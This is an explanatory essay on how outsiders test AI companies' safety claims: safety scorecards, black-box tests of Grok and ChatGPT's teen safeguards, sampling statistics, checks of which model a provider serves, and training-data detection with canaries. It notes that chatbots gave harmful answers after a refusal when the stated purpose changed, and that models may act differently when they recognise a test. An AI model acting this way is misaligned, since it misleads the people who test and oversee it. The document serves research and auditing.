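A zero is therefore stronger evidence that a company lacks a practice when companies with that practice usually publicise it. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Such a scheme works only if outsiders know about it, so perhaps 45 of the 50 publish it. Of the 55 companies that score zero, only 5 (about 9%) run a scheme. Now suppose that 50 of 100 companies protect their weights well, but only 10 publish details. Of the 90 that score zero, 40 (about 44%) have good protection. That is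 close to the 50% an observer would have estimated before looking at the documents, so the zero provides almost no evidence. By this reasoning, the eight companies that scored zero for rewarding outside reports probably did offer little, while the zeros for weight security are much weaker evidence of poor protection.

The same problem can make a careful company score lower than a careless one. For example, a scorecard with five indicators might be used to compare two invented companies, Harbour and Beacon.

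| Practice | Harbour | Beacon |
|---|---|---|
| Tests models for dangerous capabilities | Does it and publishes it | Does it and publishes it |
| Lets outsiders test models before release | Does it, says nothing | Claims it, doesn't do it |
| Restricts staff access to weights | Does it, says nothing | Claims it, doesn't do it |
| Rewards outsiders who report flaws | Does it and publishes it | Does neither |
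| Holds back models that fail safety tests | Does it, says nothing | Claims it, doesn't do it |
| **Score from documents** | **2 of 5** | **4 of 5** |
| **Practices actually in place** | **5 of 5** | **1 of 5** |

If a reporter discovered that Beacon's outside testing never happened, Beacon would fall to three points and still lead. Catching false claims lowers Beacon's score but does not raise Harbour's, which can rise only if Harbour publishes more.

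### Three newer scorecards

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve companies using only the text of their safety frameworks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The median company score was 18%. A framework that matched the best company's score on each criterion would score only about 50% (the paper gives both 51% and 54%).

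For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. The evidence included press reports, results on safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. The experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

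Stanford's transparency index instead measures how much developers disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, about a third of which concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. The average score was 41 out of 100.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety index (Future of Life Institute) | Transparency index (Wan and colleagues) |
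|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 (C+) | Middle group, average 36 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 (C) | Middle group |
| Google | 77% | 20% (Google DeepMind) | 2.01 (C) | Middle group |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 (D+) | Middle group |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | 0.65 (F) | 14 |
| IBM | 53% | Not assessed | Not assessed | 95 |

### Why the rankings disagree

IBM has the highest score ever on the transparency index, yet it scored zero for red-teaming, weight security and rewards for outside reports in the White House study. The two results cover different dates and models, but they are compatible because a company can describe its training data thoroughly without publishing anything on how it red-teams its models. The type of customer IBM serves may also explain part of its lead. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses earned around five times as many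 points as the others for disclosures about the resources behind their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on frameworks but clearly lower in the safety index. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's higher framework score to its more explicit threat scenarios and more detailed commitments to monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's framework relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The institute's experts also considered outside testing, safety research and Meta's record on child safety, none of which appears in a framework.

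When companies' scores are close, the weighting can determine which one ranks higher. Stelling and colleagues give equal weight to four parts of risk management: identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point because it scored 49% for governance and OpenAI scored 35%. If governance counted half as much as each of the other parts, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 32%. Neither weighting is obviously right. The safety index is harder to test this way because the institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential and the experts applied no fixed weights within a domain.

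Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026 with the version that dropped its commitment to pause. The institute's experts graded Anthropic after that change and still gave its framework the best grade of the nine, a B-, although one wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Some of the disagreement is about values. The institute's indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and how it engages with proposed AI safety laws. A company that opposed both on principle could lose marks without being any less careful with its models. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

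All the scorecards that cover both xAI and Anthropic place xAI well below Anthropic, but they are not independent measurements, so their agreement also deserves some suspicion. The institute took its framework indicators and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and two of the researchers behind the White House study also worked on the transparency index. Most importantly, all the scorecards rely on the same company documents, so if those documents are misleading, several scorecards can repeat the same mistake.

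### Grading OpenAI against a signed agreement

Scorers have less room for interpretation when a company has signed specific terms. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that allowed it to restructure, with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation keeping control of the new for-profit company. A year later, the *OpenAI Report Card* graded OpenAI's conduct against the memorandum and the law.

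The card's authors are critics of the arrangement and had taken a public position on its outcome before they graded it. In May 2026 they wrote to Bonta that the board structure "does not have sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". They also maintain that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit.

They conclude that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for the board but not the intent behind them. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to appoint one more director who does not also sit on the for-profit company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Two of its eleven directors now sit only on its board. Anyone can confirm this from public announcements, and the finding that OpenAI complied is especially credible because it comes from critics.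 Whether OpenAI violated the intent is a matter of opinion, as is the card's suggestion that the appointment was a public relations move.

The section on safety is weaker. Outsiders would need internal records to check whether the Foundation properly staffs and resources its Safety and Security Committee, as the memorandum requires. The card relies mainly on other facts, including the removal of "safety" from OpenAI's mission statement and the closure of four safety teams. These are reasons to worry about OpenAI's priorities, but they don't show how many people work for the committee. The card's summary also says all four closures came after the restructuring, but its details spread them over roughly two years, longer than the memorandum had existed. The card concludes that OpenAI's record "suggests it might not" have met the requirement, and the evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion.

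### Whether scoring produces evidence

Defenders of scorecards can argue that rewarding disclosure is useful because other people can check published claims. The transparency index provides some support. For the 2024 edition, the Stanford team asked companies to submit reports and discussed the scores with them over several months. The companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their flagship models. The average score rose from 37 to 58.

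The 2025 average fell back to near the 2023 level. The team had rewritten many of the indicators, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test, but some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but disclosed none of them in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that only seven of the thirteen companies wrote their own reports, and that the Stanford team compiled the other six, including Anthropic's. Companies that took part more actively scored considerably higher. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the pattern mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, which suggests that a low score puts little pressure on a company that doesn't care. xAI answered the Future of Life Institute's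 survey in earlier editions but not this time.

New disclosures are also useful only if they are detailed enough to check, and most of the claims in Chaudhury's audit were not. Wan and colleagues found that companies' evaluations similarly lacked detail, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Some disclosures are still valuable, particularly those that reflect badly on the company. OpenAI was the only company in the safety index to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it acknowledged that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute criticised it for this. Other companies may have done the same without saying so, and a grader who penalises the admission but not the silence encourages companies not to answer.

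Scoring can also counteract the incentive to promise less by marking down vague commitments, as Stelling and colleagues do. When xAI replaced its draft framework with a final version, it removed specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 had already exceeded on cyber evaluations. An outsider looking only for broken promises would find none in the final version, but a scorer can still deduct marks for the missing thresholds. This works only if companies get more credit for keeping a strict promise than for making one. Stelling and colleagues take frameworks at face value, though they acknowledge that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share its evaluation results.

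Scorers can make false claims riskier by demanding details that another person could check. Wang and colleagues refused Salesforce a point for rewarding people who report flaws, because the company had not specified that the rewards covered its AI systems. Under a similar rule, Beacon would get no credit for outside testing unless it named the testers and said when they had access. A reporter could then call the testers to check the claim.

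## Testing safety claims by querying the model

Using a chatbot can show whether it behaves as its developer promises, which documents cannot do. In black-box testing, a tester sends a model inputs and reads its outputs without seeing its weights, code or training data. Government auditors, reporters and campaign groups all use this method. In November 2026, a US watchdog found that four leading chatbots had supplied information for hypothetical attacks after first refusing, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Queries can also reveal traces of a model's training data, but that requires different statistical methods.

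### Turning a promise into a test

In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was mass-producing sexualised images of real women and of some children. On 14 January, Elon Musk's social network X announced new limits. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X's statement that it had taken measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing.

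Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test of Grok by nine reporters. They gave it clothed photographs of themselves and one another, asked it to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that the subjects had not consented. The Irish Examiner's fuller version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January.

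Whether X broke its promise depends on the phrase "the Grok account", which refers to the public account that answers posts on X. Reuters found that this account no longer produced the same flood of images, but its reporters got their images from the Grok chatbot. X may therefore have kept its promise as written, though anyone who took the announcement to cover Grok as a whole would have been wrong.

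A tester also has to turn vague wording into something measurable. Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers distinguishes criteria, which can be measured directly, from constructs, which are abstract. "Age-appropriate" is a construct, so the tester has to choose a criterion for it, such as whether the reply to a suicidal teenager names a crisis hotline. The company may reasonably object to that choice.

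The Reuters reporters used their own photographs, so the test did not humiliate anyone who had not agreed to it. They also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, all of which declined. Those refusals rule out the defence that no chatbot could have recognised the requests as abusive.

The result of a test can depend on the type of account used. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, is a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI applies to users it knows or suspects are 13 to 17. Someone who sent prompts through OpenAI's API would not encounter these features. The institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, instead sets up accounts with a specific age and has its staff hold the conversations. It concedes that a researcher using a test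 account is not the same as a teenager using the product in daily life.

The tester should set the scoring rule before reading any replies, because the definition of a failure is easy to stretch afterwards. For the institute's test of ChatGPT for Teens, psychiatrists decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource. The rule also needs a category for replies that are neither failures nor refusals. Grok did not produce a sexualised image for 24 of the 98 Reuters requests, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others, it gave no response, a generic error or pictures of different people. A scorer who counted all 24 as refusals might credit xAI's safeguards for results caused by a software fault.

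People should check the scores, even if software does most of the scoring. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit of AI agents that answer questions about financial documents, Sánchez (2026) had people recheck the automatic grader's decisions as part of a wider review and found that several conclusions depended on the grader.

Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The title of *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, refers to answers that change overnight. Testers should repeat each prompt, preferably over several days, and record the date and the exact model. Identifying the model can be difficult because an app may show only a general name.

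Finally, the tester publishes the prompts and transcripts so that the company can dispute individual scores. However, a developer can correct its model's answers to the published prompts without fixing the wider problem, and some transcripts would be dangerous to publish. As a compromise, the tester can hold back part of the material and publish a cryptographic hash of it before testing. A hash is a short code computed from a file that lets anyone later confirm that the tester did not alter the file after seeing the results.

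### How many tries are enough

Suppose a model fails on each try with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent tries all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

and for small *p* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if a tester sees no failures in 300 tries, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. A rate of 1% means 10,000 failures per million such requests, which is a lot if the requests come from suicidal teenagers.

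| Tries, all clean | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million requests at that limit | Chance of exposing a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 95% |

The last column is the test's power, *d*. Three hundred tries without a failure are good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but poor evidence against 0.1%. One failure in the 300 tries would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

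When the company has published a failure rate, an outsider can check whether their own results are consistent with it. Suppose a system card reports a rate of 1%, and an outsider finds 12 failures in 400 tries. If the true rate were 1%, the outsider would expect about four failures and would see 12 or more in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. The outsider's result suggests a true rate of between about 1.7% and 5.2%.

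The once-in-a-thousand figure depends on the company's 1% being exact. If that 1% came from 4 failures in 400 tries, it would be uncertain too, and two testers of the same model would see a gap this large in this direction about 4% of the time. Both calculations are valid only if the two sides used comparable prompts. If the company sampled ordinary requests for dangerous information and the outsider wrote deliberately tricky ones, 1% and 3% could both be right.

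The formulas also assume independent tries, and repeats of one prompt are not independent. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to OpenAI's API, 20 times each, and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful. If the 1,200 tries were independent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

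However, only 36 of the 60 prompts ever produced a harmful response, and about 89% of the 720 responses to those prompts were harmful. The outcome depended mostly on the prompt and very little on chance, so the sample is closer to 60 independent responses than to 1,200. Even if the 60 prompts were a random sample of what troubled teenagers ask, the margin of error would be about 13 points, and the researchers had picked them by hand.

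### ChatGPT and simulated teenagers

Besides sending the 1,200 API requests, the Center's researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts as invented 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. The researchers sent 20 prepared prompts from each account, taking up to two hours per account. They compared the results with OpenAI's published rules, including its Model Spec, in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave, including that they should not encourage or enable self-harm.

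ChatGPT gave advice on self-harm within two minutes of Bridget's registration and later wrote suicide notes for her. When it refused a request, simply changing the stated purpose often got an answer. The Center also found that ChatGPT did not verify ages or ask for evidence of parental consent, although OpenAI's terms required consent for users under 18. One sign-up is enough to show that the check was missing, so this finding needs no statistics.

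The 53% is widely quoted as a measure of how ChatGPT treats children, but it comes from the API requests, not the three accounts. The accounts received a harmful answer to 45 of the 60 prompts, compared with 36 for the API, even though the researchers sent each prompt to the API 20 times. The Center suspects that hidden instructions in the app make ChatGPT more compliant. Another possible explanation is that the researchers kept pressing when the app refused and followed up on its suggestions. They also defined harmful broadly, as any answer that "could result in injury or unsafe behavior", and the prompts ranged from requests for suicide methods to a question about foods that relieve stress.

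OpenAI did not dispute the transcripts in the reply that CBS News quoted. A spokesperson said that some conversations start out benign and shift into more sensitive territory, and that the company was developing better tools to detect distress. The point about shifting conversations fits the long chats with the three personas better than the API test, in which the same prompts repeatedly drew harmful responses.

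In October 2025 the Center published a comparison in which GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts and its predecessor GPT-4o to 52, according to Futurism. The Center's head, Imran Ahmed, accused OpenAI of selling an "upgrade" that generated more potential harm. The totals only weakly support his claim, because if the models were equally safe and the tries independent, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in six. The replies to individual prompts are better evidence, since GPT-4o declined to write a fictional suicide note and GPT-5 agreed to.

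OpenAI answered that the study predated an update in early October. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared the default model of 15 August with the one launched on 3 October, and reported that its work on sensitive conversations had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Both sides could be right, but OpenAI used its own prompts and automatic graders, so someone would have had to send the Center's 120 prompts again to learn how the new version handled them.

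The Center published its latest test in November 2026, after OpenAI had promised to notify parents when a child seemed to be in crisis. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41% of responses to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% when the testers used simple techniques to get round refusals, and that ChatGPT almost never notified the parents. The fall from 53% to 41% is evidence of progress only if the prompts and the scoring were the same. The 41% and 82% rates also measure different things, because safeguards that protect a child who asks once and accepts a refusal would not stop a determined one.

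The same approach works on a company's procedures. OpenAI tells users in the European Union that they can report harmful content through a web form. The Center for Countering Digital Hate opened an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and submitted 20 reports. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of them (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). Twenty reports are enough to show a problem when nearly all of them fail, but they all came from one account, so a fault affecting that account could explain most of the missing responses.

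### ChatGPT before and after a launch

The Youth AI Safety Institute had a better way to judge whether ChatGPT was improving. It ran a full set of prompts on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, before OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. After confirming that its accounts had the new mode, it reran the same prompts, more than 4,000 in all. The choice of prompts is therefore unlikely to explain a change between the rounds. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the new mode from the effects of anything else OpenAI changed in ChatGPT during those weeks.

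Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm, and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But ChatGPT became less likely to name a hotline in reply to prompts that, in the clinical reviewers' view, called for a crisis resource. It did so 33% of the time before the launch and 23% of the time afterwards (Fowler (2026), *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). It also directed teenagers to a specific doctor or mental health professional less often, in 58% of cases compared with 68% earlier.

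The fall in hotline referrals is stronger evidence of a real change if it is based on more responses. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that psychiatrists had flagged 251 prompts. If each percentage is based on 251 responses, chance would produce a change this large about one time in 80. If the 251 were split between the two rounds, it would do so about one time in 13.

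According to Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, OpenAI replied that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period. This does not contradict the institute's findings, because if more teenagers raised suicide with ChatGPT after the launch, the number of hotline messages could rise even as each conversation became less likely to contain one. Resolving the question would require OpenAI's logs.

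The dispute over parental alerts is harder to judge. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert. The four alerts they received all came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

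After the tests, OpenAI disclosed that linking the accounts can take several hours and argued that much of the testing had happened before the links were complete. That would explain the missing alerts on new accounts even if account history had no effect. The institute answered that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours, but this hardly settles the question, because three hours is within "several". Fowler gives a stronger reply, that failures continued well beyond the window. A clean test would be to link new accounts, wait two days and repeat the conversations. If the alerts still failed to come, the delay could not be the reason.

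Alerts that start hours after linking are a problem if parents expect immediate protection. OpenAI said the delay gave it time to check that it was not connecting a teenager to the wrong adult.

The wording of OpenAI's claims also affects two other findings. OpenAI says it estimates users' ages and moves minors to the teen mode even if they signed up as adults. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from adult accounts and said they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them. OpenAI says its prediction can take up to two weeks, so a one-week test cannot refute the claim, but it does show that a child could go a week without the full protections. The institute also faulted Study Hours, a period in which parents can have chats start in a tutoring mode, because teenagers could easily leave that mode, although OpenAI intended to let them.

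The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. Readers can accept its measurements but dispute the rating, which depends on how heavily the institute weighs rare but severe harms. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum of 95% for recognising clear crisis disclosures. The institute says it requests information from the company before testing and shares its findings before publication. It gets some of its funding from makers of products it evaluates.

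### Why a fair test can still mislead

Testers choose prompts that are likely to expose a failure, so the failure rates they report do not describe typical use. A 53% rate of harmful answers to prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs does not mean that 53% of teenagers' chats contain harmful answers, and no outsider knows how often teenagers send such prompts. But companies promise safeguards for these uncommon requests, which are still numerous because more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week.

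A product can change during a test or between the test and its publication. Reuters asked xAI whether it had altered Grok between its two rounds of testing and got no answer. Grok's rate of producing sexualised images fell from 82% to 67%, but a gap of that size would appear by chance at least one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing. When a company replies that it has already fixed the problem, the tester can rerun the prompts if they were recorded exactly. A label such as "chatgpt-4o-latest", which the Center used to match the app as closely as possible, makes that difficult because the model behind the label changes.

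Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Twenty prepared questions about suicide, sent one after another from a new account, do not look much like a teenager's ordinary use of ChatGPT. If recognising the test makes a model more cautious, the failures a tester finds are still real, and ordinary users may see more of them. But finding no failures is then much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Recognising the test could also make a model less cautious, if it treats the request as fiction and answers more freely than it would if a child seemed to be in danger.

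To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a tester can write two versions of each prompt, one that reads like a test question and one set in an ordinary conversation with a plausible history. If the failure rates differ, the model is responding to the style of the test, and the more natural version is the better guide to its usual behaviour. Similar rates are some reassurance, but a capable model might recognise both versions as tests.

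Companies can also ban testers' accounts. OpenAI's usage policies warn that violations may lead to action against an account, though OpenAI took none against the Center's three accounts, despite the requests sent from them. A ban can distort the results, because a company that closes accounts after the worst requests leaves the tester with scores for the milder ones. A ban may also mean that the safeguard is working. A tester should therefore record it as an outcome, with the prompt that preceded it, and not just continue from another account. Researchers who do this work have little legal protection, which regulators could change.

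### Checking which model answers

A test of a named model is of little use if the provider is serving a different one. The concern is greatest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies sell access to. A provider could save money by serving a compressed copy or a smaller model without telling customers, and its quality and safety behaviour could differ from what the developer reported.

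Because the weights are public, a tester can run a reference copy and compare its answers with the provider's. A single answer reveals almost nothing, since even the right model words its replies differently each time, so the tester compares how often each answer appears. Suppose that a model, asked 200 times for a number between one and ten, answers "seven" 120 times on the tester's own computer and 90 times through the provider. To see whether chance explains the gap, the tester mixes all 400 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 200, and records the difference in the number of sevens. Over thousands of repetitions, a gap of 30 or more appears about four times per thousand, so chance is a poor explanation.

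Real tests compare whole replies to many prompts, and the tester should choose one overall measure of difference beforehand. With a hundred separate comparisons, a few would look suspicious by chance even if the provider were honest.

A positive result shows that something differs, but not that the provider lied. Different randomness settings, hidden instructions added to each request, or small differences in how hardware rounds numbers can all change how often each output appears. The tester should match the settings and, before testing the provider, compare two genuine copies of the model on different machines to see how much they differ.

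Outsiders have no reference copy of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to compare answers with. They can detect a change by comparing the same service on two dates, or a mismatch by comparing the developer's own API with another company's resale of the same model. But they cannot confirm that either one is the model described in the system card. A developer could make this easier by publishing a sample of answers from the version it tested, for outsiders to compare with the service's answers.

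### Whether queries are enough

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (2024) argues that rigorous audits require more than the ability to query a model. Testers who have the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, instead of guessing at prompts. They can also retrain a copy to find out whether it still has dangerous knowledge that it refuses to share, and examine its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Testers who can only send queries may find a failure without learning its cause, and may miss one that a better prompt would have triggered.

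The argument holds for claims that a model cannot do something. Three hundred refusals show only that those 300 prompts failed to elicit an answer. The 3/*n* rule applies only to prompts of the same kind, so it does not cover a better prompt that an attacker might find after a month of searching. A larger sample does not answer Seth and Sankarapu's objection about hidden objectives either.

Even access to the weights would not be enough to test claims about how a product treats its users, because the disputed features (parental alerts, age prediction and teen settings) are all outside the model. Outsiders can also query a public product without signing a contract that gives the company a say over publication.

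Developers could answer many objections to black-box testing without handing over any weights. They could give testers the exact name of the model version that produced each reply, access to older versions for rerunning tests, and accounts exempt from bans. In the dispute over parental alerts, just a record of when OpenAI finished linking each of the institute's accounts would have been enough.

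## Testing claims about training data

A trained model can retain traces of its training text, and outsiders can sometimes find them by querying the model. This gives them a way to test two common claims, "we do not train on your chats" and "we did not train on this book".

Claims about training on "this book" or "your chats" need precise definitions before they can be tested. "This book" could mean only the full text, or also the passages that reviewers quote and fans copy onto websites. "Your chats" may exclude chats from users who agreed to training, or summaries that the company writes from chats. Some facts about training data leave no trace to look for. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that querying a model can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data.

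Membership inference means guessing from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. The usual clue is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they trained on, so the simplest test classifies a text as training data if its loss falls below a set threshold.

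But a model also predicts clichéd prose well without having trained on it, so an accuser has to know the test's false positive rate, the probability of accusing a developer whose claim is true.

### Why outsiders cannot measure the error rate

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that no outsider can measure how often membership inference wrongly identifies data as part of a large commercial model's training set. Membership inference therefore cannot supply a training data proof, meaning evidence that would convince a third party, such as a judge, that a model was trained on particular data.

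In a thought experiment, a developer collects a training set that includes a book, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove the book before training the model. Someone who claims the model was trained on the book has to show that the model's observed loss on the book would be very unlikely if the developer had removed it. The direct way to show this is to train many models on the same data without the book, run the test on each, and count how often it wrongly indicates that the book was used.

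Researchers can test claims about a small model's training data in a laboratory by retraining the model without the data in question. Outsiders can't do this for ChatGPT or Claude, because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and training even one model of that size would cost too much.

Accusers have run their tests on other texts that the model certainly never saw and counted the false alarms. This doesn't measure the chance of a false alarm on the disputed text. Suppose that, because of randomness in training, half of the models trained without a certain book would still predict it well, though they would predict every other unseen text badly. An accuser who tests thousands of other unseen texts would get no false alarms and report an error rate of zero, but if the model wasn't trained on the book, the chance of a false accusation would be 50%.

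### Choosing better comparison texts

Researchers have tried to improve the comparison by choosing the other texts more carefully. They most often choose text published after the model's cutoff date, when its training data ends. The model cannot have trained on this text, but the text also differs from older text in ways that affect the loss. For example, a model whose data ended in 2022 would probably predict an article about the Chinese balloon that drifted over North America in early 2023 worse than one about the 2016 election, whether or not it had trained on the election article. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such differences were enough to separate the two groups of texts, and in which existing tests mostly stopped working once researchers removed the differences.

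A "debiased" comparison uses texts from just before and just after a model's training cutoff to try to remove differences between the groups that are unrelated to training. Meeus and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, did this for OpenLLaMA, using scientific papers posted in the month before its February 2023 cutoff and the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. However, this approach can't help the author of a 1997 novel, because it only tests texts published near the cutoff. It also relies on the cutoff being exact, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some material from after its official date.

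The debiased comparison can also miss text that a developer did use. Suppose a developer copied a newspaper's website in 2022 and finished collecting other data in April 2023. The training set would not include the newspaper's articles from March 2023, so a test of those articles would find nothing, even if the developer had trained on twenty years of earlier ones. Recent articles are also harder to detect because they have had less time to spread across the web, and models memorise text better when it appears many times.

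The third approach compares how well a model predicts a published text and its author's unpublished drafts. If the model predicts the published version much better, the author infers that the developer trained on it. But a final version is usually more polished than a draft, which could by itself make it easier to predict. A more serious problem is that publication changes what other people write, so the model may have learned from their writing rather than from the text itself.

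Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that trained on Wikipedia but never on the novels would still predict the version with "Harry Potter" better, because Wikipedia has pages about him and none about Leo Osborne. A fair comparison would require replacing Harry Potter throughout the web and then retraining the model. The same problem weakens the argument, made by some authors suing OpenAI, that ChatGPT must have trained on their books because it could summarise them. It might have learned enough from pages about the books.

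### Planting random identifiers

The comparison becomes sound if the text is chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number, called a canary, to each article before posting it. After the model is released, the publisher measures its loss on the article's real number and on the other numbers that could have been chosen. If the real number has one of the lowest losses, the model was probably trained on the article.

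Write *X* for the set of possible numbers and |*X*| for its size. If the publisher makes an accusation only when the real number is among the *k* with the lowest loss, then

false positive rate ≤ *k* / |*X*|.

However a model that did not train on the article ranks the numbers, at most *k* of them can be in its top *k*. The publisher drew the real number at random, independently of the model, so the chance that this number is in the top *k* is at most *k*/|*X*|. The publisher doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model, because the randomness comes from the publisher's own draw.

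There are a billion nine-digit numbers, counting those that start with zero. If the real one ranks in the top 10, the false positive rate is at most one in 100 million. Ranking all billion would take an enormous number of queries, so the publisher can instead draw 999 alternatives at random and rank the real number among them. It would come first by chance at most one time in 1,000.

The bound holds only if the publisher draws the number uniformly, which rules out a date or a memorable sequence, and the number has no influence on the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in the page's code, where a web crawler collects it but readers don't see it. If other websites copy the article with its hidden number, a high rank still shows that the model trained on some copy, but the developer could truthfully deny having taken it from the publisher's site.

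A judge would also want to know that the publisher had not searched for a number that the model favoured. An archive copy of the page dated before the developer trained the model would rule this out. The publisher must also report every test. If it marks 1,000 articles and checks each number against 999 alternatives, there is a 63% chance that at least one of its numbers will rank first even if the developer used none of the articles.

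*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes testing whether a model was trained on a text by planting canaries in it that human readers would not notice, with a false positive rate controlled strictly enough for a court. Developers can strip hidden text from web pages before training, which would make the test miss real use but would not cause false accusations. Canaries also cannot be added to books that are already on sale.

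### Watermarks and long passages

A watermark spreads a random signal through the wording of a text. Software uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and favours green ones as it writes. A model trained on enough of this text picks up a slight preference for green tokens. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens in the model's output and calculate how likely that count would be by chance. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage has 28 green tokens where ordinary writing would have about nine, and the probability of this happening by chance is 7 in 100 trillion.

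That number is for a passage with a strong watermark. If only part of a model's training data carried the watermark, the model would show a fainter preference, and a tester would need more output to detect it. Zhang and colleagues report that detection works with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked, but no single author or chatbot user supplies close to 5% of a large model's data. The method also requires software to write or rewrite the text, which most novelists would refuse.

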